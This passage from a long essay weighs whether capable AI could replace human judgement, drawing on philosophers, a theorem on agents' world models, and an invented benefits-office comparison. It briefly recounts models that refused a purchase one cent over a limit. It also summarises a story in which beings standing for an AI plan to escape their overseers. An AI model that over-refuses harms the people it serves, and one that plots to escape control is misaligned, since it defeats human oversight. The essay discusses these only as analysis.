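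Part of this worry is still justified. The language models that refused to buy flour at one cent over a friend's limit had generalised from "respect the limit" in a way that most people would not. *ProRAC* (2025) found that when language models reason about actions, some of their errors still resemble the frame problem, such as losing track of the state of objects or overlooking an action's indirect effects. But these errors were occasional, and one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, did well on all three of the study's benchmarks. Language models can also learn what people find reasonable without having a body, by training on the enormous amount of text that people with bodies have written, which hardly seemed possible in the 1980s.

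*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) updates Dreyfus with this in mind. It grants that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, capture context, but objects that they do so by calculating how strongly each word bears on the others, without caring about any of them. On this view, they can handle uncertainty, which probabilities can measure, but not ambiguity, which requires someone with something at stake. Unlike Dreyfus's objection to Minsky, this one doesn't predict a particular failure. If a machine picks the one relevant fact out of a thousand, its choice is right whether or not it cares. The objection matters for the omission argument only if not caring eventually leads to worse decisions.

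### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper on the limits of correctness put people and computers in the same position, since both work from partial models. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he described something people can do about their partial models that machines so far cannot.

Brian Cantwell Smith called what computers are good at *reckoning*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a talk, he describes it as a calculating kind of rationality that includes learned models as well as older programs. *Judgement*, in his sense, is deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", which requires more than a good decision in a particular case. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage containing this description in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death.

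Smith thought that people divide the world into objects in ways that support their projects, rather than finding it already divided. In his view, someone with judgement remembers that the division may be wrong and cares if it is. Computers, he said, don't "give a damn", a phrase he took from the philosopher John Haugeland. The radar system at Thule sorted echoes into attacking missiles and other things. Whether the sorting was correct made no difference to the system, so nothing prompted it to check for a third possibility. The people at the threat-assessment conference very much wanted to know whether missiles were really coming, and they looked for reasons to doubt the alarm.

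Smith did not think machines were barred from judgement in principle. He wrote that neither deep learning nor any other proposal at the time would lead to genuine intelligence, and that nobody in AI had begun to work out what building judgement would involve. Mitchell thinks this is still true. But Smith expected people to have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design". He was afraid that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, and would gradually come to expect only reckoning from each other.

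One reply is that Smith described judgement as the standard to which human thinking *should* aspire, which implies that people often fall short of it. A tired official who stamps forms without reading them is only reckoning. The other reply is that engineers may be able to get the useful effects of caring without the caring itself. They can build a system that checks sources against each other and flags inputs that make no sense. Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, takes Smith's view to imply that no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input, even in principle. That claim is too strong, because current language models will usually flag a medical record that gives the patient's age as 240.

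Smith could answer that somebody had to build these checks, or training happened to produce them, whereas a person who cares will keep looking even when the checks run out. That seems true of some people. It would matter most in failures that nobody had anticipated, but we would need evidence to know whether people do better than machines in those cases.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

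Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that the brain is a complex system which no computer can model. Their conclusion also depends on a premise that Rapaport singles out for criticism, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.

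A complex system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. Simon (2023), reviewing the first edition, lists seven features of such systems. These include elements and boundaries that change over time, a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and behaviour that depends on a shifting context. Weather and stock markets are examples.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), their reply to critics, relies mainly on the feature of *non-ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is non-ergodic if the average over many cases differs from what happens to a single case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large group of players gains about 5% per round on average. But a player who starts with $100, wins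 once and loses once has $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. That is a loss of about 5% per round, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. In the long run almost everyone loses nearly everything, while a few players win enough to keep the average rising.

Machine learning relies on averages too. Developers measure a model's average error on a set of examples to estimate its average error in use. The estimate is reliable only if later cases follow the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith think human affairs never meet this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture. A low error in testing therefore does not guarantee a low error in use.

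That is correct, but having no guarantee of success is different from being certain to fail. A young doctor has also learned from past patients and has no guarantee about the next one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But they also describe themselves as strict materialists, so on their own account the brain is a physical object that copes with the world, even though nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the brain or the world.

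Skeptics of full automation would say that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run mathematical models. This is true in the sense that every program is a mathematical object, but a program can match something's performance without accurately modelling it. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters, although nobody has modelled a grandmaster's brain.

Simon makes a similar point about the environment. To the extent that people cope with hurricanes at all, their best tools are imperfect computer models. If those models are enough for people to cope, they are enough for a machine too, and otherwise neither can cope. *Why machines do not understand*, an earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith (2023), compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. The comparison rather helps their opponents, since a forecast predicts next Saturday's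 weather better than a person looking at the sky.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Forecasters may never predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can easily simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Uploading your own mind might require an exact copy, but a machine with human-level intelligence only has to be a system of the same kind, and it may not have to be as complex as a person.

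Conversation is a test of whether a machine needs a mathematical model of a behaviour to perform it. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argued that there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour in human dialogue, so no program can implement one. It concluded that AGI is impossible, since AGI would have to emulate dialogue. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though nobody has the kind of mathematical model the paper considered necessary. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that this emulation is partial and that language models make mistakes no person would. But if "emulate" means "reproduce completely", a machine may be able to do a person's work without emulating anyone.

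Rapaport objects that Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith ask for perfection. They say self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't offer this, and that what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents goes down. He also notes that they give no proof of their impossibility claim comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Smith said in a University at Buffalo announcement (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

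Some of Landgrebe and Smith's opponents also overstate their case. One popular argument is that the brain is a physical system, that a large enough quantum computer could simulate any physical system, and that AGI must therefore be possible. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle behind this argument is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reply to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to engineers who train a system to do a job. The paper also describes the necessary models as unobtainable "in practice", a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility.

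The same paper disputes the evidence from benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in a popular programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate a score, while some of the flawed problems lowered it by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on continually renewed tests because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

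Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Language models constantly answer questions that nobody has worded in quite the same way before, and Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, counts gold medals in mathematics competitions among the achievements of AI reckoning. A prediction about truly unfamiliar kinds of situations is harder to settle, but it is at least a claim about performance, which the omission argument depends on.

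### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), who have backgrounds in computing and biology, look for the difference between people and machines in how living things find uses for objects. They observe that a screwdriver can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, because they depend on what someone wants and what else is available. Nobody can deduce one use from another either, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking a coconut takes a hard, sharp corner.

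An algorithm, they argue, works deductively from a stock of objects and properties that its designers have fixed, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine them in new ways but can't add to the stock. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect a sharp corner, but it would have no way to determine that the corner matters and the block's position does not. It could succeed only by luck, since none of the intermediate steps would show progress. They conclude that AGI is impossible within "the current algorithmic frame".

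People do not have a list of uses either, so the lack of one cannot be what stops the robot. A fixed stock of elements can also express things that nobody has listed. The first written description of every invention was an arrangement of familiar letters. A language model also combines a fixed set of text fragments, and it can write about coconuts even if its designers never thought of them. It does need a way to find the few useful arrangements among the countless useless ones. A robot that knows nothing and moves at random has no way to do this, but its failure is little evidence that a machine would fail after learning what sharp corners do to other hard shells. The claim that algorithms only deduce seems to repeat the confusion Turing found between laws of behaviour and rules of conduct. A program's output may be a guess even if each step follows strictly from the one before.

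Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that some models are learned, and answer that designers still choose the variables and the measure of success, so the machine has no goals of its own. They also say that an AI agent's actions do not come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a language model's weights are such a history, because training produced them.

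Roli and colleagues draw their best evidence from simulated evolution. In programs such as Avida, digital organisms compete, reproduce and even become parasites, but their complexity always stops growing eventually. The researchers attribute this to the programs' fixed set of possibilities. The simulated worlds are also tiny and simple compared with the Earth, which might explain the result just as well.

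Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument from objects to relevance in general. They say that algorithms operate in a "small world" where someone has already defined the problems, while organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous cues and have to work out what their problem is before they can solve it. A formal search for the relevant features would need an earlier search to set its limits, which would need another, and so on. In their view, organisms avoid this regress because they have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, which makes some things good for them and others bad. Jaeger still held this view in July 2026, when the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) gave the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

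But people often judge relevance by someone else's goals. When a nurse decides which patient a doctor should see first, she considers what threatens the patients' lives, not her own. If she can work from other people's needs, a machine might be able to as well. A trained disposition can also stop the regress, as it does with Kant's rules.

Both papers also concede more than their titles suggest. Jaeger and colleagues claim only that no algorithm can capture the process of finding relevance *in its entirety*, and they allow that algorithms can mimic it. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell a sophisticated mimic from a true agent by observation, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They defend their account mainly as a better explanation of living things, which may well be a good reason for biologists to accept it. But the omission argument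 needs cases where the mimic decides worse than a person would.

### Which differences a machine could acquire

A body is the easiest of these to supply, since robots already have one. Dreyfus thought a machine would need a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains, and he said in 2007 that computer models of that kind "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". This was a forecast about engineering, and he gave no reason why it should hold forever. If he was right about what bodies contribute, people should keep an advantage longer in work such as judging how much pain a patient is in than in work such as approving loans.

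Whether a machine could have a stake in the outcome depends on what counts as a stake. Training already changes a model when it scores badly, so outcomes do affect it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would not accept this as a stake, since he thinks that only systems that manufacture themselves can set their own goals. If he is right, ordinary software could never have a stake, but a machine made from living cells might. Roli and colleagues suggest building such machines as a way past the limits they describe. They add that AGI able to choose its own goals would not share ours and that people might be unable to control it. Having a stake of that sort would therefore be a poor reason to let a machine make decisions on other people's behalf.

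Thought that no computation can reproduce would be out of reach for digital computers, but not necessarily for every machine. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is made of ordinary matter, and people often build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves list as too complex to analyse exactly. Simon suggests that neural organoids, programmable assemblies of living nerve cells, already have all seven features of a complex system. Even if people think in a way that computers cannot, this supports the omission argument only if it leads them to decide some cases correctly that every possible computer would get wrong. None of these authors has identified such a case.

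## The case that a capable enough AI could replace human judgement

Even if machines could eventually do any kind of thinking that people do, a machine might still not know what a person knows about the case in front of them. Showing that machines could match human thinking is therefore not enough to show that they could replace human judgement. The best argument that a capable enough AI could do so has four premises: people also work from partial models, a replacement only has to do better than they do, a capable agent can repair its model when it fails, and a stronger mind learns more from the same evidence.

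### People have partial models too

A doctor who examines a patient for ten minutes knows what she saw, what she asked about and what she remembers from her training. If the patient forgot to mention an allergy, her model of the patient leaves it out, just as a computer's would.

Omission proves little by itself. If "machine" and "person" are swapped in the omission argument, the conclusion becomes that only a machine can supply the missing detail, so people can never fully replace machines. The earlier steps support this conclusion just as well as the original one.

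People and machines both simplify reality, so that fact alone favours neither. Two maps can both be incomplete when only one shows the bridge you need to cross. People and machines often miss different things, which could be a reason to keep both.

Two researchers at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagreed in 2026 about how to compare AI with human judgement. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) argued that AI often makes organisations' decisions less rational even when it makes their predictions more accurate. He drew on *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, time and mental capacity, and so settle for options that are good enough. In Jemielniak's view, AI has "merely shifted the boundaries" by replacing some human limitations with machine ones that are harder to see.

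Jemielniak describes four ways this does harm. AI optimises for a measurable stand-in for the real goal. One American healthcare algorithm, for example, underestimated the needs of Black patients because it measured need by cost, and less had been spent on them for the same level of illness. AI also leaves out the context of individual cases, as when automated welfare systems turned away homeless people who lacked a fixed address. People defer to its recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them. Finally, organisations get out of the habit of asking whether they have the right target, and he thinks AI systems cannot do this for them.

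In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska (2026) accepts that all of this happens but objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement, since organisations run entirely by people also stop questioning their assumptions. She cites Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who found that organisations tend to correct errors within their existing norms without examining the norms, and Diane Vaughan's study of how bureaucratic routine kept people from recognising the danger before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. She adds that algorithms sometimes help by making a pattern of decisions visible and open to challenge.

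Her objection applies to the welfare example. A clerk whose form has a compulsory address box may turn the same applicant away, but a clerk can write "care of the shelter" in the box, which the automated systems did not do. Przegalinska wants designs in which people and machines complement each other, and is not arguing for replacing people. She agrees that today's narrow systems cannot question how a problem has been framed.

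Jemielniak's point about deference applies only while there is a person left to defer, so it is more a reason to avoid partial automation than an objection to full replacement. An organisation could act on it by removing either the machine or the person. His point about stand-ins is a bigger problem for supporters of replacement, because a more capable system will pursue the wrong measure more effectively. A capable AI might well be able to identify cost as a poor measure of need, but its developers would have to get it to act on that.

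### Doing better without being perfect

If people and machines both make mistakes, replacement depends on how the mistakes compare. Suppose a benefits office tries out an AI on 10,000 applications that its clerks have also decided, with these invented results:

| Kind of application | Number | Clerks' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 270 | 45 |
| Long, complicated records | 900 | 180 | 40 |
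| No fixed address | 90 | 5 | 35 |
| Pages scanned in the wrong order | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **455** | **130** |

The AI fails on every application with its pages out of order, a mistake no clerk made, and it does badly with homeless applicants. But overall it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as the clerks. Anyone who looked only at its strangest failures, or only at its total number of mistakes, would get the wrong impression of it.

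The AI does better on average, but to fully replace the clerks it would have to do at least as well as them in every case. Better results for other applicants do little for the people whom the clerks treated correctly and the AI did not. Even if the AI's 35 mistakes about homeless applicants include all 5 of the clerks' mistakes, there are 40 such people: 30 homeless applicants and the 10 applicants with muddled pages.

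A clerk may get a case wrong on Friday afternoon that she would have got right on Monday, so it is more exact to compare probabilities of error. Let *m*(*c*) be the probability that the machine gets case *c* wrong, and *p*(*c*) the probability that a person does. The machine is better on average if the sum of *m*(*c*) over all cases is smaller than the sum of *p*(*c*). Full replacement requires *m*(*c*) ≤ *p*(*c*) for every *c*. A machine that meets this condition also does at least as well on average, but a machine that is better on average may still be worse than a person on some cases.

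Supporters of replacement can object that it is unreasonable to require an AI to do at least as well as a person in every case. One clerk hardly ever meets that standard against another, yet offices replace retiring clerks all the time. But a new clerk has colleagues who make different mistakes and can catch some of hers. If one AI handled every application in the country, it would make the same mistake everywhere, and under full replacement no person could correct it. So it makes sense to require more of an AI that fully replaces people than of a new clerk.

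The office could keep its clerks only for the two kinds of application they handle better, if it had a way to identify them beforehand. Supporters of replacement go further and argue that a capable AI would learn to handle those applications itself.

### An AI that repairs its own model

Jemielniak writes that AI systems "begin with a fixed problem definition and optimize within it". That describes the welfare software well, but an AI agent doesn't have to work that way.

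Suppose the agent's model predicts that 1 application in 1,000 will have no address. A single application without one is no cause for alarm, because rare things happen. But the office received 90 in 10,000, when the model predicted about 10. Chance almost never produces a gap that large, so the agent can conclude that its model is wrong before it knows why.

The agent could then phone some of the applicants and learn that many are staying at a shelter. It could experiment by sending a few of them letters care of the shelter and seeing whether they reply. It might also notice that the address box served two purposes, which were to show that an applicant lived in the area and to give the office somewhere to send letters. A homeless applicant can often meet both needs without an address, so the agent could replace the box with two separate questions. For the muddled scans, it could start reading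 page numbers, which amounts to adding a sensor.

For the supporters' argument to work, the agent must be able to find and fix every omission that matters, though the new model can still be incomplete.

Finding the agent's mistakes is harder than this example suggests. If it wrongly rejects people and they give up, its records will show a rejection and no complaint, just as they would if it had been right. To discover the mistake, it would have to follow up a sample of the people it rejected. Repair also tends to come after somebody has suffered. A benefits office can still pay people what it owes them, but there may be no chance to correct a missile-warning system's mistake.

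An agent with broad knowledge of the world can avoid some of these first mistakes. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about homelessness could probably identify the problem with the address box at once. But the models that refused to buy flour priced one cent over a friend's limit presumably also had the knowledge that a cent is trivial, so having the relevant knowledge isn't always enough.

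An agent that can redraw its own categories is also a safety risk, because it can redraw them badly, for instance by dropping addresses altogether and paying the same person twice. If the agent has rewritten itself since it was tested last month, those tests are weaker evidence about how it behaves now. A cautious office might therefore freeze the model after testing it, but the model would then lose the ability to adapt, which this part of the argument relies on.

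### Asking people and letting them decide

The obvious objection is that an AI that phones applicants still relies on people. It gets the missing detail from someone who knows the situation first-hand, as it would have to if the omission argument is right.

Giving someone a fact is different from deciding what to do about it. A patient tells the doctor where it hurts, but the doctor makes the diagnosis. If an AI questions a hundred people, weighs their answers, disbelieves some of them and then decides, it still needs people for information, but it has replaced their judgement.

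The information an AI receives is sometimes itself a human judgement. An experienced nurse may report that a patient "doesn't look right" although every measurement is normal. She has already decided which of many small signs matter, and she may be unable to list them. Whether she or the AI makes the decision depends on who prevails when they disagree. If the AI sends for a doctor whenever she says this, she is in effect deciding. She is only a source if the AI treats her remark as evidence and might still decide against her. It could give the remark weight because, for example, the patients she worries about turn out to be ill four times as often as others.

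The same test applies to a patient who says she is allergic to the drug the AI has chosen. If the AI considers her warning but can still give her the drug, she is informing it. If her refusal stops the AI regardless of its decision, she has an override. Most people would want her to have one, but partly because it is her body, and that reason would hold even if the AI were usually right.

So an AI could fully replace human judgement even if people spent all day answering its questions, as long as they could put what they know into answers. But they might not stay good at this. The nurse probably learned to spot such patients by having to make decisions about them, and successors who only answer questions may never learn what is worth reporting. Better sensors might make up for this, but nobody can count on that.

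### Getting more from the same evidence

A very capable AI might not need to ask so much. The best-known illustration is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The flickering stops after a month and a half, by which time people have received 4,194,304 bits (yes-or-no signals).

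In the story, people spend years searching for structure in the signal. One leading theory is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives. It fits small movements of those objects, and people start working out the laws that govern them. The third picture forces a major correction, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. They eventually conclude that they are in a simulation run by aliens who are much slower than they are and not very bright. By the time the aliens are trying to teach them the word for "rock", the people understand the aliens well enough to plan an escape. The people stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us.

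Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. One bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. But twenty ideally informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2²⁰) equally likely ones. He complains that people hear there is a limit and assume it must be close to what they are used to.

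A computational physicist gives the most detailed criticism in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The physicist argues that real data are repetitive, so the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The data may also lack the relevant information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The physicist also shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, asks them how anyone could deduce general relativity from the two, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made without any theory of gravity.

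Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. The physicist takes him to mean that the superintelligence would judge the right theory likely. A commenter defending Yudkowsky argues instead that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, so a superintelligence would consider both from the start. The physicist's own point that the apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship helps this defence a little, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with much the same thought. Still, a superintelligence could come up with a theory without knowing that it is true, and decisions usually require some confidence about which possibility is real.

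Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows where greater intelligence stops helping. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and some evidence *E*:

odds of *A* against *B* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* if *A*) / P(*E* if *B*)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, so even a superintelligence could not find the undetected cyclist from the loop's reading alone.

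A detail missing from a record has often left traces elsewhere. Suppose a hospital's records don't mention a patient's penicillin allergy, but they do show that eight years ago a doctor stopped a course of penicillin after two days and prescribed something else. A busy doctor might miss that line. A capable enough AI could connect it with the drug now proposed and ask the patient whether they had reacted to penicillin.

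This is much less than Yudkowsky claims, but it is enough for the argument. The physicist agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, and that no real AI would be limited to two pictures. Supporters of replacement need an AI that learns more than people do from the same evidence and can collect more. Some things may be unpredictable for any physical mind, including a human one. *That Alien Message* cannot show that such an AI is possible, because its author decided that the characters would succeed.

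### What success in mathematics shows

Some of the evidence for this case comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that settled a question about the equations describing moving fluids, which had been open for roughly 90 years. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

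These results strongly support the claim that AI can get more out of the same information than people have, since mathematicians had known the definitions for generations. But they are little evidence that AI can handle details a model leaves out, because in mathematics the model is the subject matter. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function that mathematicians defined, so no fact left out of the definition can turn up later and change the answer, the way an overlooked cyclist can change the right decision at a junction.

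A small gap remains between what mathematicians mean and what they write down. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof using four criteria from Xena's blog post on how to interpret such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Software could confirm three of them, which were that the code compiles, that the proof is valid, and that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The fourth was that the statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities relied on careful vetting by experts. A benefits office would find it much harder to get experts to agree on a formal statement of what it wants.

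The fluid equations describe something outside mathematics, but the proof is about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. The agents proved that, according to the equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so, as OpenAI explains, the equations would no longer describe the fluid at that point, and one would have to track individual particles. The agents therefore found a place where the model must differ from reality, but people knew from physics, not from the proof, that real fluids have no infinite speeds.

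An AI also gets unusually reliable feedback in mathematics, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. Most decisions about benefits or patients have no such checker. An AI might reason just as well in a benefits office and never detect that its pages were in the wrong order. Tests on real work are therefore better evidence of how it would do there than results in mathematics.

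## How complete any mind's picture of the world can be

An AI that can ask questions, add sensors and revise its categories could repair many omissions in its model. But some researchers think mathematics and physics set limits that no intelligence could overcome, however long it thought. These limits would apply to a superintelligent AI as much as to a benefits clerk, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems is about what computers in particular cannot do. If the limits are real, every machine will get some cases wrong, but people may get the same cases wrong too.

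### Capable agents need models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned whether an intelligent agent needs a model at all. In 1991 he proposed that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot can look at what is in front of it, act and look again without building an internal representation. Such a robot would have no model to leave things out of, so the omission argument would fail at its first step.

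Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers meant it to.

In the proof's setup, an environment consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. For example, a machine may be in the state "broken", and replacing a fuse may move it to "working" with probability 0.6. Each move is called a *transition*. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

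A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence, and a goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's *failure rate*, *d*, compares it with the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

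The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that replacing the fuse restarts the machine with probability *P*. The robot must press a red or green button and then repair 100 breakdowns. Pressing red means it succeeds if the machine restarts at most 30 times, and pressing green means it succeeds if the machine restarts more often than that. If *P* is 0.6, about 60 restarts are likely, so a competent robot presses green. As the threshold rises from 30, the robot will switch to red at around 60. An observer can work out *P* from the point where it switches, even if nothing inside the robot looks like a table of probabilities.

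The observer's estimate will not be exact. Richens and colleagues prove that its error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

For an agent that never does worse than the best possible one (*d* = 0) on goals of up to 101 sub-goals (*n* = 101), this gives:

| Probability of the transition (*P*) | Largest error | Error as a share of *P* | Depth needed to cut the error to 10% of *P* |
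|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 14% | 201 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | 1,801 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% | 19,801 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% | 199,801 |

So flawless performance on goals with a hundred sub-goals guarantees a fairly good model of common events but almost nothing about rare ones. For an event as rare as the muddled scans in the benefits office (the bottom row), the possible error is more than four times the probability itself. To reduce that error to a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to be flawless on goals with nearly 200,000 sub-goals.

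An event with a probability of 0.001 will most likely never happen in 100 tries, and the same is true of any event with a probability below about 0.007. A robot that believes the probability is 0.0001 and one that believes it is 0.006 will therefore both be right to press the same buttons, and will do so.

The bound limits what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. It does not prove that capable agents are ignorant of rare events, because an agent might know a probability exactly without ever facing a choice that reveals it. Richens and colleagues add that their method can underestimate an agent that has a good model but plans badly. Still, an observer who has only seen an agent succeed at long tasks cannot be sure that it knows about one-in-a-thousand events.

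Knowing how often something happens is also different from knowing what to do about it. The clerks in the benefits example handled every muddled scan correctly, and could have done so without knowing how common such scans were.

Raising the failure rate *d* from 0 to 0.5 increases the guaranteed maximum error for an even chance only from 0.07 to 0.10. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

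The most important assumption for the omission argument is that the list of states is fixed. The theorem specifies how well an agent must know the probabilities of moving between states that someone has already distinguished, but it doesn't address whether the list is complete. The designers of the Thule radar had no state for an echo from the moon, which is a different error from underestimating its probability.

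The assumption that the agent sees everything matters less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The estimate is less precise for random agents, which can hedge between two options instead of working out which is better.

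This extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states. An agent that makes its first choice correctly can do as well as possible at these goals by moving at random afterwards, but it has to know the probabilities to make that choice correctly. It may then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, a traffic signal whose goal is to turn green whenever its loop registers a vehicle can achieve that goal perfectly without containing any information about bicycles.

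Part of Brooks's view still holds. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about transition probabilities. Many simple controllers are roughly like this. Brooks was also arguing against explicit representation, while the model in the theorem may be implicit in the agent's choices. But looking again tells an agent only about the present. To choose between repairs that will take a month, it needs some way to predict the likely results of each.

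Richens and colleagues conclude that the ability of "any agent, natural or artificial" to handle new tasks depends on how well it can learn how the world works. When no one can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and must keep learning while it acts. It can then learn no faster than new experience becomes available.

### An agent smaller than its world

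Diagrams in machine learning textbooks usually show the agent in one box and its environment in another. Someone playing a video game is similarly outside the game and can in principle know everything about it. But a robot in a hospital is part of the hospital. The AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term *embedded agency* for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand.

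An embedded agent cannot store a complete record of its world, because its memory is only one part of that world. A memory of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2^*b* possibilities, and a world that contains the memory and much else has more. The agent's actions also change what it is modelling. If the benefits AI starts accepting applications addressed care of a shelter, more people at shelters may apply, and its figures for homeless applicants will then be out of date.

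A small agent can know the rules of its world exactly, because a few lines can state rules that govern an enormous number of things. But it cannot hold all the particular facts, and edge cases usually depend on those.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), set out the *big world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent may be unable to learn one best way to behave and stick to it. They concluded that the agent does better to use its limited capacity for its current situation and keep adjusting. For example, a delivery robot might learn this week's roadworks and forget last week's.

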